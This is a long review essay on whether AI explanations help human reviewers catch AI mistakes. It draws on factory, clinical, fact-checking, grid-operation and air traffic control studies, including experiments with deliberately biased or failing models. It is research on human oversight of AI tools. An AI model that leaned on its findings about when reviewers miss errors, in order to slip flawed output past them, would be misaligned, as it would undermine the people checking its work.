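The best evidence that explanations can help trained people catch errors comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 factory workers to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI system gave each board a quality score. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the board differed from a faultless one. The researchers then ran a similar online experiment in which 113 American radiologists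 looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: followed correct AI output | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: overruled wrong AI output | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists: followed correct AI output | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: overruled wrong AI output | 57.7% | 50.8% |
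| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound items that people pass and the share of faulty items that they catch.)

With heatmaps, the factory workers improved on both measures of review and still took about five seconds an image. Nearly three-quarters of them also outperformed the AI alone. The radiologists' accuracy improved too, but only because they followed the AI more often when it was right. They overruled fewer of its mistakes, and they found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps.

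The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made only five mistakes in each experiment's set of images, two missed faults and three false alarms. The factory workers' gain therefore amounts to about half a mistake per worker, and the radiologists' loss to about a third of a mistake each. The factory workers' gain was statistically significant, but the radiologists' loss may be due to chance.

A heatmap is probably more useful on a circuit board than on an X-ray because the worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who is directed to a faint shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion. The factory AI also had a higher balanced accuracy than the X-ray AI (95.6% versus 82.2%), so the type of image may not be the whole reason.

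Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a harder test in 2023 by deliberately making the AI wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heatmaps showed which parts of the X-ray it had used.

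The researchers also showed the clinicians output from deliberately biased models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps revealed the bias by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Accuracy still fell by about nine points when clinicians saw the heatmaps, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

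The heatmaps correctly showed the model's reasons, which were irrelevant, so better explanation methods would not have solved this problem. The clinicians had to realise that a highlighted rib meant the model was using the rib, and then decide how much to discount its output. The second step is difficult because an answer reached for a bad reason can still be right. A model may diagnose pneumonia only because the patient is 85, but that patient may well have pneumonia. Each clinician also saw only three cases from a biased model, so they had little chance to spot a pattern.

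Other clinical results are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's output and 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The experiment is one of only eight studies in the review, about 16% of the total, rated as having a low risk of bias.

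### Written explanations

In 2026, Cohen's team also tested explanations in words. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The last row of the table shows the score for accepting every answer.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
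|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| (Accepting everything) | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Only the people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. They scored highest on both measures of review, so they did not improve just by accepting the AI's answers. But each group had only 20 people, who saw 80 wrong answers in total, and even the best group left 42 of them uncorrected. The difference in corrections between groups is also less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrections, and one set is probably a copying error.

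The same kind of explanation did badly on the visual puzzles. People who read a language model's account of the pattern corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest figure of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. A reader can compare a written argument about a law-school question with the text of the question, line by line. A written description of shapes has to be translated back into the picture first. (Whether a language model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer is a separate question, and a reader who finds a hole in the argument has grounds for doubt in either case.)

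Explanations made less difference in an experiment on fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to judge eight claims with the help of a language model that was wrong on half of them. Everyone saw the model's verdict, its percentage certainty and two documents they could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The researchers expected the second explanation to reduce overreliance.

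People accepted 35.5% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with a verdict explanation and 32.1% with an uncertainty explanation, but the differences were not statistically significant. They rated both kinds of explanation more helpful (3.88 and 3.80 out of 5) than a bare restatement of the verdict (3.32). Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers, reprints the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities that need separate tests.

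People in this experiment could either accept a verdict or choose to "do more research", so they could reject a wrong verdict without knowing the right one. This is more like a dispatcher asking for a second opinion than choosing another switching plan.

### Evaluative AI when the AI is wrong

One test of evaluative AI was more encouraging. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network. The participants were laypeople recruited online, and they had to choose which provision of German criminal law each post broke. One group used a conventional assistant that highlighted one provision and gave a reason. Another used an evaluative assistant that listed arguments for and against each candidate provision without highlighting any. A third group had no AI help.

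Everyone with an assistant saw one post where it was right and one where it was wrong. When it was wrong, 74% of people with the evaluative assistant still chose the correct provision, compared with 46% of those with the conventional one. In these cases, the researchers had biased the evaluative assistant toward the wrong provision by giving that provision the stronger arguments.

The researchers used three kinds of error. In a near-miss, the AI favoured a closely related provision, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. In an overbreadth error, it favoured a provision that was too broad, and in an out-of-scope error, it favoured one that was legally irrelevant. Near-misses reduced accuracy most, and the evaluative assistant helped most with them. Its advantage was smaller for out-of-scope errors, which people caught more often. This is promising for infrastructure, because a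 trained operator is more likely to accept a plausible wrong plan than an absurd one.

When the AI was right, people chose correctly in 82.0% of cases with the evaluative assistant and 86.7% with the conventional one. This difference may be due to chance. If the four percentages are accurate, the conventional assistant would produce more correct choices overall once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. A utility might still prefer the evaluative assistant, because one missed error can do more harm than many slightly worse routine decisions. Decisions also took longer with the evaluative assistant, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

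Although people chose the right provision more often, raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the reasons they wrote in their reports, with either assistant or without one. The paper's abstract suggests that the conventional assistant can make these reasons worse, but its results do not show this. The experiment both removed the highlighted recommendation and added arguments about the alternatives, so it cannot show which change helped.

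### Averages over many experiments

Reviews that combine experiments mostly compare how well people perform with and without AI. They measure the difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation) and corrects for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation higher than the other's.

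*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is what one would expect if people cannot tell which cases the AI gets wrong. Someone who is less accurate than the AI and overrules it more or less at random will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

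In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. They reported on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Newer AI systems have therefore not removed the problem. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

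In the 2026 analysis, gains over people alone were larger when the AI explained its output. Vaccaro and her co-authors call this result exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. The whole gain could also come from people agreeing more often with correct AI output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that AI usually helped clinicians but that explainability had both good and bad effects.

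One reason for the mixed results may be that people in experiments rarely find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

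People who received explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of person or AI working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but it rests on 24 comparisons and its interval is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those 24 comparisons may explain the difference. Feedback could plausibly help, though, because an engineer who learns which alarms were false can also learn what the explanations of false alarms look like.

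Averages like these are only a rough guide for critical infrastructure, because almost none of the figures above weight errors by their potential harm. A utility keeps a reviewer partly to stop rare, very harmful errors, and one who stops them may be worth having even if routine decisions become slightly less accurate.

### Call workers who saw wrong scores

The most informative case outside the laboratory arose by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often a zero in place of the real value, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong.

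De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than displayed, but only about 30% of the others. More than half of the under-scored families who were visited went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other visited families. The workers had therefore identified families who needed help but whom the tool had scored too low.

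Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it, which led to unnecessary visits. They closed the other 43% of the wrongly labelled reports despite the extra step. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high but did not trigger the label.

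The workers evidently used the tool's scores without depending on them entirely. Their decisions followed the true scores more closely after the tool was introduced than before. Among reports that the model would rate as highest risk, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. This suggests that the workers did not avoid the tool's errors simply by ignoring it.

Besides seeing the score, they had heard the call, which was not part of the model's input. They could also look up the correct values in the county's records where the model had received zeros. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

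The tool did not explain its scores, so in this case experts resisted errors without explainable AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if the tool had displayed the model's inputs, workers might have seen the zeros and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the neat summary and stopped opening the records. Workers overrode many individual scores, but a correct override does not reveal why a score is wrong, and the fault remained until someone found it by other means.

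The study examined decisions that workers had already made, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. It cannot show which of the three advantages mattered most. Even so, it suggests that a utility that buys an AI tool should keep a way for engineers to see the raw readings without going through the tool.

### Automation bias and the cost of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when an engineer takes a healthy transformer out of service because of a false alarm. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Explanations mostly address errors of commission, because an engineer who receives no alarm usually has no explanation to read.

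De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research showing that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, and that people's experience and confidence in their own decisions also affect it. People who expect to answer publicly for a decision are less prone to it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, is a common cause of underreliance. Researchers have found automation bias mainly in tasks with a knowable right answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and algorithm aversion mainly in predictions of human behaviour.

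Accepting output without a check is not always a bias, however, since checking takes time. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the output is wrong and a chance *d* that a check would reveal this. If acting on a wrong output costs *L*, a check that costs *c* is worthwhile when

*c* < *q* × *d* × *L*

Suppose 10% of transformer alarms are false, a check catches 80% of the false ones, and each needless outage wastes 20 hours of work. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 hours, so it is reasonable for an engineer to skip one that takes two hours. An explanation that directs the engineer to one suspicious thermometer might cut the check to half an hour, which would make it worth doing. But the engineer spends the time while the utility bears most of the loss from an outage, so engineers may still check less than the utility would like.

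Explanations can also reduce checking. If a fluent explanation makes an alarm seem more likely to be right, the engineer's estimate of *q* falls and checking seems less worthwhile, even though the alarm is no more reliable than before. An explanation therefore helps most when it makes the answer easier to check. This would explain much of the pattern in the experiments. Factory workers could verify a highlighted spot at a glance and readers could verify an argument against a short text, but the clinicians' heatmaps did not make the diagnosis any easier.

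In a study by Warren and colleagues, 83% of people without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Many people seem to have relied on the explanation instead of the evidence. Their decisions were no worse, perhaps because some opened the documents when an explanation looked weak. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

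People also seem more likely to check evidence when it is easy to reach. The documents in this experiment were one click away on the same screen, and only three of the 208 people never opened any. In an earlier experiment with links to outside sources, which Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. The tasks differed, so the screen layout may not explain the whole gap. But a grid operator is probably more likely to check a sensor reading displayed beside a recommendation than one in another program.

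### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach, cognitive forcing, requires people to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. An engineer would look at the transformer's readings and write down "probably a faulty thermometer" before the software showed its 80% risk estimate. The engineer can then compare the two, and would have to change a recorded view to accept the software's estimate.

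Cohen's 27 participants answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to the AI's by about 42%. Sticking with a confident answer protects people from wrong advice when their confidence is justified, but it served these participants poorly. They were right only 37% of the time alone and finished below 50%, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show how much the order mattered.

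The wording of the task can have a similar effect. When Warren and colleagues piloted their experiment, they first asked people whether each claim was true or false. In the first three sessions, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study how people used the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its prediction. A utility that wants independent judgement could ask "What is wrong with this transformer?" before "Do you accept this alarm?"

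Both methods take time on every decision, including the many that the AI gets right. Like Evaluative AI, they suit decisions that allow days for review. In an emergency, requiring experts to answer first could delay a correct action, so it would be more sensible to practise answering first in training.

### Experts, trainees and lay participants

An experienced engineer and a trainee need different things from the same explanation. The engineer already has an idea of what a failing transformer looks like and mainly needs to know where to check. The trainee doesn't yet, and may learn what "normal" means from the model, including its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers hired after the tool arrived would have resisted its wrong scores as well as those who had worked without it. They could not test this with their data, but a utility will face the same question as its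 older staff retire.

*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) describes a growing gap between new experts, who understand AI but know less about their field, and older experts, who know their field better but understand less about AI. Simkute proposes explanations that teach both kinds of knowledge and vary with the expert's experience, the level of risk and the time available. These are design proposals based on earlier research and workshops, so their effect on error-catching is still unknown.

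The kind of explanation people need also depends on whether they can change the decision. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers who use AI systems in their jobs. Clinicians made the final decision and wanted explanations that helped them verify the AI's suggestion. Bank staff had to tell customers about loan decisions that an automated system had made, and wanted reasons they could pass on. An explanation can be useful to bank staff in that position without leading anyone to correct an error.

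Much of the newer evidence comes from people without relevant expertise. The fact-checking and illegal-content experiments used lay participants, and the puzzles and law-school questions required no professional knowledge. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 paper on explanations for heart specialists, says researchers often use lay people or simplified tasks because experiments with experts take so many resources. Lay results may still transfer to experts. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory staff. But an online worker can see a missing component almost as well as an inspector can, which is unlikely to be true of a fault in a power network.

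A utility can test its own staff as Jabbour's team did, by planting known errors in a training exercise and counting how many people catch with and without explanations. The test would need more errors than the five in each of Senoner's experiments. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of errors caught, it would need roughly 90 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. Ten engineers per group could supply these by reviewing nine planted errors each, or somewhat more because some engineers are better reviewers than others.

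## Power grid and air traffic control rooms

Several grid and air traffic organisations have tested AI advice with their own operators, in control rooms or simulators. These are the people who would review the advice, but most trials measured whether they liked, understood or accepted it, not whether they caught its mistakes.

### What operators do and how long they have

A grid operator keeps the current in every line within its limit. Under the N−1 standard, the grid must also stay within its limits if any one element, such as a line or a transformer, fails. When a forecast or an alarm shows an overload, the operator can reroute current by switching connections at substations, change the output of power stations, limit consumption or use batteries. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe engineers who rely heavily on experience,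 looking for a remedy by hand and then checking it in a simulator.

Every remedy has a Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes, and the operator needs 12 minutes to telephone the substations and have the switching done, which leaves eight minutes to decide. If an AI tool takes five of those minutes to compute a plan, three remain for review, so an explanation that takes four minutes to read is useless, however faithful it is. The operator would have had time to read the same explanation the evening before.

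An air traffic controller tells pilots to change heading or height so that aircraft stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots get 15 nautical miles closer every minute. If they are 80 nautical miles apart at the same height, the controller has five minutes before they come too close, while also watching other aircraft. Some decisions allow more time. A supervisor who expects heavy traffic can plan an hour or two ahead to split a busy sector of airspace between two controllers.

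*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers' current tools predict flight paths and warn of possible conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them. Trials of AI advice for controllers therefore take place in simulators. In power grids, GridOptions has already reached a control room.

### How GridOptions presents its plans

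GridOptions helps operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, relieve congestion by reconfiguring substations. Opening a switch called a busbar coupler splits a substation into two parts, which changes how current flows through the surrounding lines. This is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many switch combinations to try by hand. The first version covers nine substations in an area where new solar parks have produced unfamiliar flows.

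Operators use the tool in the evening to prepare for the next day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the full process:

1. The tool loads a model of the grid and the forecast of generation and demand.
2. It quickly estimates the load on the lines for every permitted arrangement of the substations at every point in the day, both with everything working and after single failures.
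3. It combines arrangements into strategies, each of which specifies how the substations should be connected throughout the day. A good strategy keeps loads low, switches rarely and opens few couplers. These aims conflict, so the tool repeats the search many times with different priorities.
4. It groups the strategies by the substations they use and picks the best few from each group, so that operators see real alternatives instead of many versions of one idea. This leaves about 20 to 30 strategies.
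5. It recalculates the loads for these strategies with the more exact simulator that operators already use.
6. The operator compares the strategies in a summary table, opens detailed load-flow tables for the promising ones, looks at drawings of the substations to see which switches would move, and chooses.

None of these steps uses a trained model. Viebahn and colleagues classify the optimisation as AI and mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up.

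Suppose the summary for one day looks like this, with each percentage showing the highest load on any line after the worst single failure:

| Strategy | 08:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 | Couplers opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 96% | 118% | 104% | 0 |
| A | 91% | 99% | 93% | 1 |
| B | 86% | 94% | 89% | 3 |

If the operator does nothing, a single failure could overload a line at noon or in the evening. Strategy A prevents this but leaves almost no margin at noon. Strategy B leaves more margin but involves more switching. An operator who doubts the solar forecast might choose B, and one with a busy shift ahead might choose A. The tool is a form of Evaluative AI because it leaves the operator to weigh the evidence for each strategy.

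The tables explain a plan by its physical consequences, so the tool avoids most of the difficulty of explaining it faithfully. But every row depends on the same forecast and grid model. If the sun is stronger than expected, all the rows may be wrong together, and comparing them will not reveal this. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contain errors and want to re-evaluate the strategies on real-time data.

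For its first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of strategies instead of the full process. Computing new strategies every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar one thoroughly before using it. The tool tests the shortlisted strategies against each new day's forecast. Developers can update the list, perhaps once a month, after going through the new strategies with the operators.

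This moves the slowest part of the review outside the shift. When operators have to choose a plan, they already know the options and only need to judge how well each one suits tomorrow's conditions. However, the list may lack a good plan for an unusual day, when operators most need help.

Operators also cannot yet enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, so an operator who has a better idea must test it in another program. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* recommends adding this comparison. It also suggests alerting operators when the tool recommends an action they have not seen before, so they know where to spend their time.

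### What the GridOptions evaluation measured

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions in the control room with all eight of its users, who are senior operators at TenneT. Working one at a time, the operators each completed 11 small tasks and answered a questionnaire about trust. Three then returned to do broader tasks without guidance and rate the tool's usability and workload.

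| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The trust score reflects mild optimism among operators who had little experience with AI tools and disagreed about how much transparency they needed.

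The recordings show 20 steps in a typical review. The operator opens the tool, chooses the data, looks at the default strategy, and finds the overloaded hours and then the overloaded lines. The operator then adds alternative strategies to the table and examines the best one in the same way. In the last two steps, the operator opens the substation drawing and sees exactly which switches would move. Operators sometimes skipped these steps because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping them saves time when the plan is familiar, but an operator who is used to skipping the drawing could miss a change in it.

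These results show that operators can use the interface, but not that they catch bad advice. As Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the tool never offered a poor solution during the test. The usability score is also probably too high, since the researchers chose two of the three operators for their excellent results in the earlier tasks. A workload of zero suggests that the test was much less demanding than a difficult shift.

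TenneT could test whether operators catch errors by planting a strategy that relies on a switch under repair, or a forecast that omits a solar park. Testing eight operators with one planted error each would reveal little. Even if all eight noticed the error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate would be about 31%. If each operator caught ten different errors without a miss, the limit would fall to about 4%, provided that the 80 judgements were independent.

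### Personalised advice and transparency in MAHALO

MAHALO, a European research project, asked whether AI should solve air traffic conflicts the way controllers do, or solve them its own way and help controllers understand how. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested both ideas with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). They excluded two controllers from the analysis because their data contained errors, leaving 32.

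The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand so that the researchers could learn how each of them worked. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a simulated sector in which software handled the routine traffic and suggested a new heading for one aircraft when two were in conflict. This advice came in three versions. Personal advice imitated the individual controller. Group advice imitated the controllers as a group. Optimised advice did not take controllers' habits into account and was designed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

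The researchers combined each version with three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed the controller only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest added a short text, including the system's target separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. They could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice completely.

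Transparency had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding and response time. If anything, the controllers responded slightly worse to more transparent advice.

Personalisation had inconsistent effects. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the advice meant to imitate them. The researchers had too little data to train the personal models properly, so they built them from patterns in how each controller had solved repeated versions of a conflict. Most controllers had not solved it the same way every time.

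A clearer pattern appeared when Westin and colleagues divided the controllers by how much separation they usually left between aircraft. Half usually left about as much as the optimised advice aimed for, and the other half's preferences were farther from it. Extra transparency generally made the second half change the advice more, except in one Swedish scenario. In one Italian scenario at the highest level of transparency, the median change to the advised separation was zero among controllers with similar preferences and 2.57 nautical miles among those with different preferences.

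This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong. The researchers divided the controllers after noticing that they fell into two clusters. With seven measures, three levels of transparency and two scenarios in each country, there were 84 possible comparisons between the two halves, and about four would look significant by chance. The paper lists 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction.

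### Whether lower acceptance is a failure

MAHALO's transparency did not lead controllers to accept more advice, but Westin and colleagues reject that as a goal. They argue that transparency should help controllers make an informed decision about whether the advice suits the situation, and that a controller who understands the advice better may have more reason to change it.

In one Italian scenario, the system aimed to keep aircraft 6.6 nautical miles apart. A controller who prefers 9 may not see the difference from a line on the screen, but the text shows it. A controller who reads the text and then widens the gap has reviewed the advice. With only the line, the controller may accept the advice without realising that the spacing is tighter than they prefer.

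Still, changing the advice did not necessarily improve the decision. The legal minimum separation is 5 nautical miles, so the original advice was safe, and the wider gap may make an aircraft fly farther. When several solutions are safe, a controller may change the advice only out of preference, and MAHALO seems to have measured mostly such preferences. To find out whether transparency improved the decisions, researchers would have to compare the advised and final solutions on separation, extra distance flown and new conflicts caused by the change.

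The trial suggests that controllers read the extra information and acted on it, as they would need to do to catch many errors. If the text had given a target of 3 nautical miles, they would probably have noticed the error. They would be less likely to notice that the system had left an aircraft out of its calculation, because the same aircraft could be missing from the diagram.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which is based on MAHALO and a related project, concludes that advice brings the greatest benefits when it closely matches controllers' preferences, and that transparency is not necessarily required if the system is effective. MAHALO's mixed results only partly support these conclusions. Personalised advice also weakens review, because a system that imitates a controller may repeat the controller's mistakes,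 and the controller has little reason to question advice that looks familiar. The guidelines cover part of this problem by saying that AI should not simply copy human decisions and should give its reasons when it departs from a controller's preference.

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study, found that air traffic controllers are less likely to seek an explanation when the AI's solution matches their own approach. Skipping the explanation is an efficient use of time if the AI and the controller reached their solutions independently. If the AI learned its approach from the same controller, the match is weaker evidence that either is right.

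### Why experts preferred the plain display in ARTIMATION

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes an experiment from the related ARTIMATION project that compared three ways of showing controllers a solution to a conflict. A genetic algorithm produced the solutions by generating many sets of flight paths, keeping mostly the best ones, and repeatedly combining and altering them.

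The plain display, called Black Box, showed the new flight paths and the instructions to give each pilot. A heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would conflict with another. A storyboard showed the solution as a sequence of pictures, along with an alternative solution and the last manoeuvre that would still work if the controller waited.

Twenty-one people took part, probably 11 experts and 10 students. The paper's abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, but the methods section supports the first count and lists the experts' jobs, and Cocchioni and colleagues report the same numbers. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training.

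For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for up to a minute, and drew their preferred solution. Afterwards, all 11 experts said they preferred the plain display, mainly because it was straightforward and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, three chose the heat map, and one chose the storyboard.

The explanations did not seem to help the experts understand the advice either. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of how the advice was generated at 4.0 with the plain display, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, although the differences were not statistically significant. Some participants complained that the heat map covered important information on the radar screen. The experts may therefore have been rejecting two awkward designs, and a less obtrusive explanation might have worked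 better. The plain display also resembled tools they already knew.

The experiment measured preferences, understanding, trust and brain activity, but the paper does not report how often people caught bad advice. An expert may dislike an explanation that would have exposed a mistake, and people can like explanations that do not help them, as in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

The experts' comments help explain why they cared so much about speed. They tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the AI's. If the two differed, they had to think again while traffic kept moving. One controller was reluctant to accept a different solution because he might be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly if something went wrong. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations add to a controller's workload under time pressure, and recommend leaving them out when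 someone has to decide very quickly.

Controllers still need to review the AI's solutions when the explanation is removed. They also said that they might be more willing to accept the AI's solutions in complex situations or when their workload was high, which is when they would have the least time to check. A plain display could let them act faster on bad solutions as well as good ones.

Hurter and colleagues suggest using explanations for planning, for training and for studying unexpected behaviour after the event. Controllers could learn in training how the algorithm works and where it is weak, then use the plain display on duty. Some participants liked the idea of using a debriefing to compare different ways to solve the same conflict. Two warned against introducing AI too early, because trainees might copy its strategy before developing their own.

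The recommendation is sensible, but it comes from interviews, and the experiment did not test explanations in planning or training. A trial could train one group of controllers with explanations and another without, then test both on the plain display with some faulty advice included. Suitable training software is already in development. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent with a timeline that instructors can replay step by step to see each conflict, the strategy the agent chose and the resulting changes to flight plans.

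### Trials in which the automation went wrong

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 people did a simulated air traffic task with one of two kinds of automation, or both. One kind highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close to each other, and left the person to resolve any conflicts. The other resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed only once for each participant, so the experiment resembled work with a reliable system, where operators get little practice at spotting failures.

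The table compares how many people missed the failure with the number who missed it when they had only the automation that resolved conflicts:

| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
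| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting worked, people also noticed the resolving automation's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. They could see that something was wrong because a highlighted pair of aircraft stayed on a collision course. When the highlighting failed too, it made matters worse. Bowden and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the highlighting to decide where to look.

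Many explanations also direct attention, as the highlighting did. A list of the inputs behind a recommendation can help an operator find a mistake among them, but it can also draw attention away from an input the system ignored. In this experiment, the highlighting helped when it could still be right after the resolving automation had gone wrong. A utility could similarly have a separate program, with its own data where possible, identify overloads for the operator. If the same faulty program produces both the plan and the list of overloads, the two will probably agree.

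In Project Bluebird, British researchers and the air traffic company NATS watched controllers review poor decisions that AI agents had made on their own, rather than planted errors. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from sessions in which controllers thought aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules based on expert interviews, and Falcon optimises the plans for many aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the screen marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant, and Falcon's display also showed its plans.

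The controllers used these displays to diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another, they knew it was a poor decision to keep giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, but they could not understand why Hawk did so.

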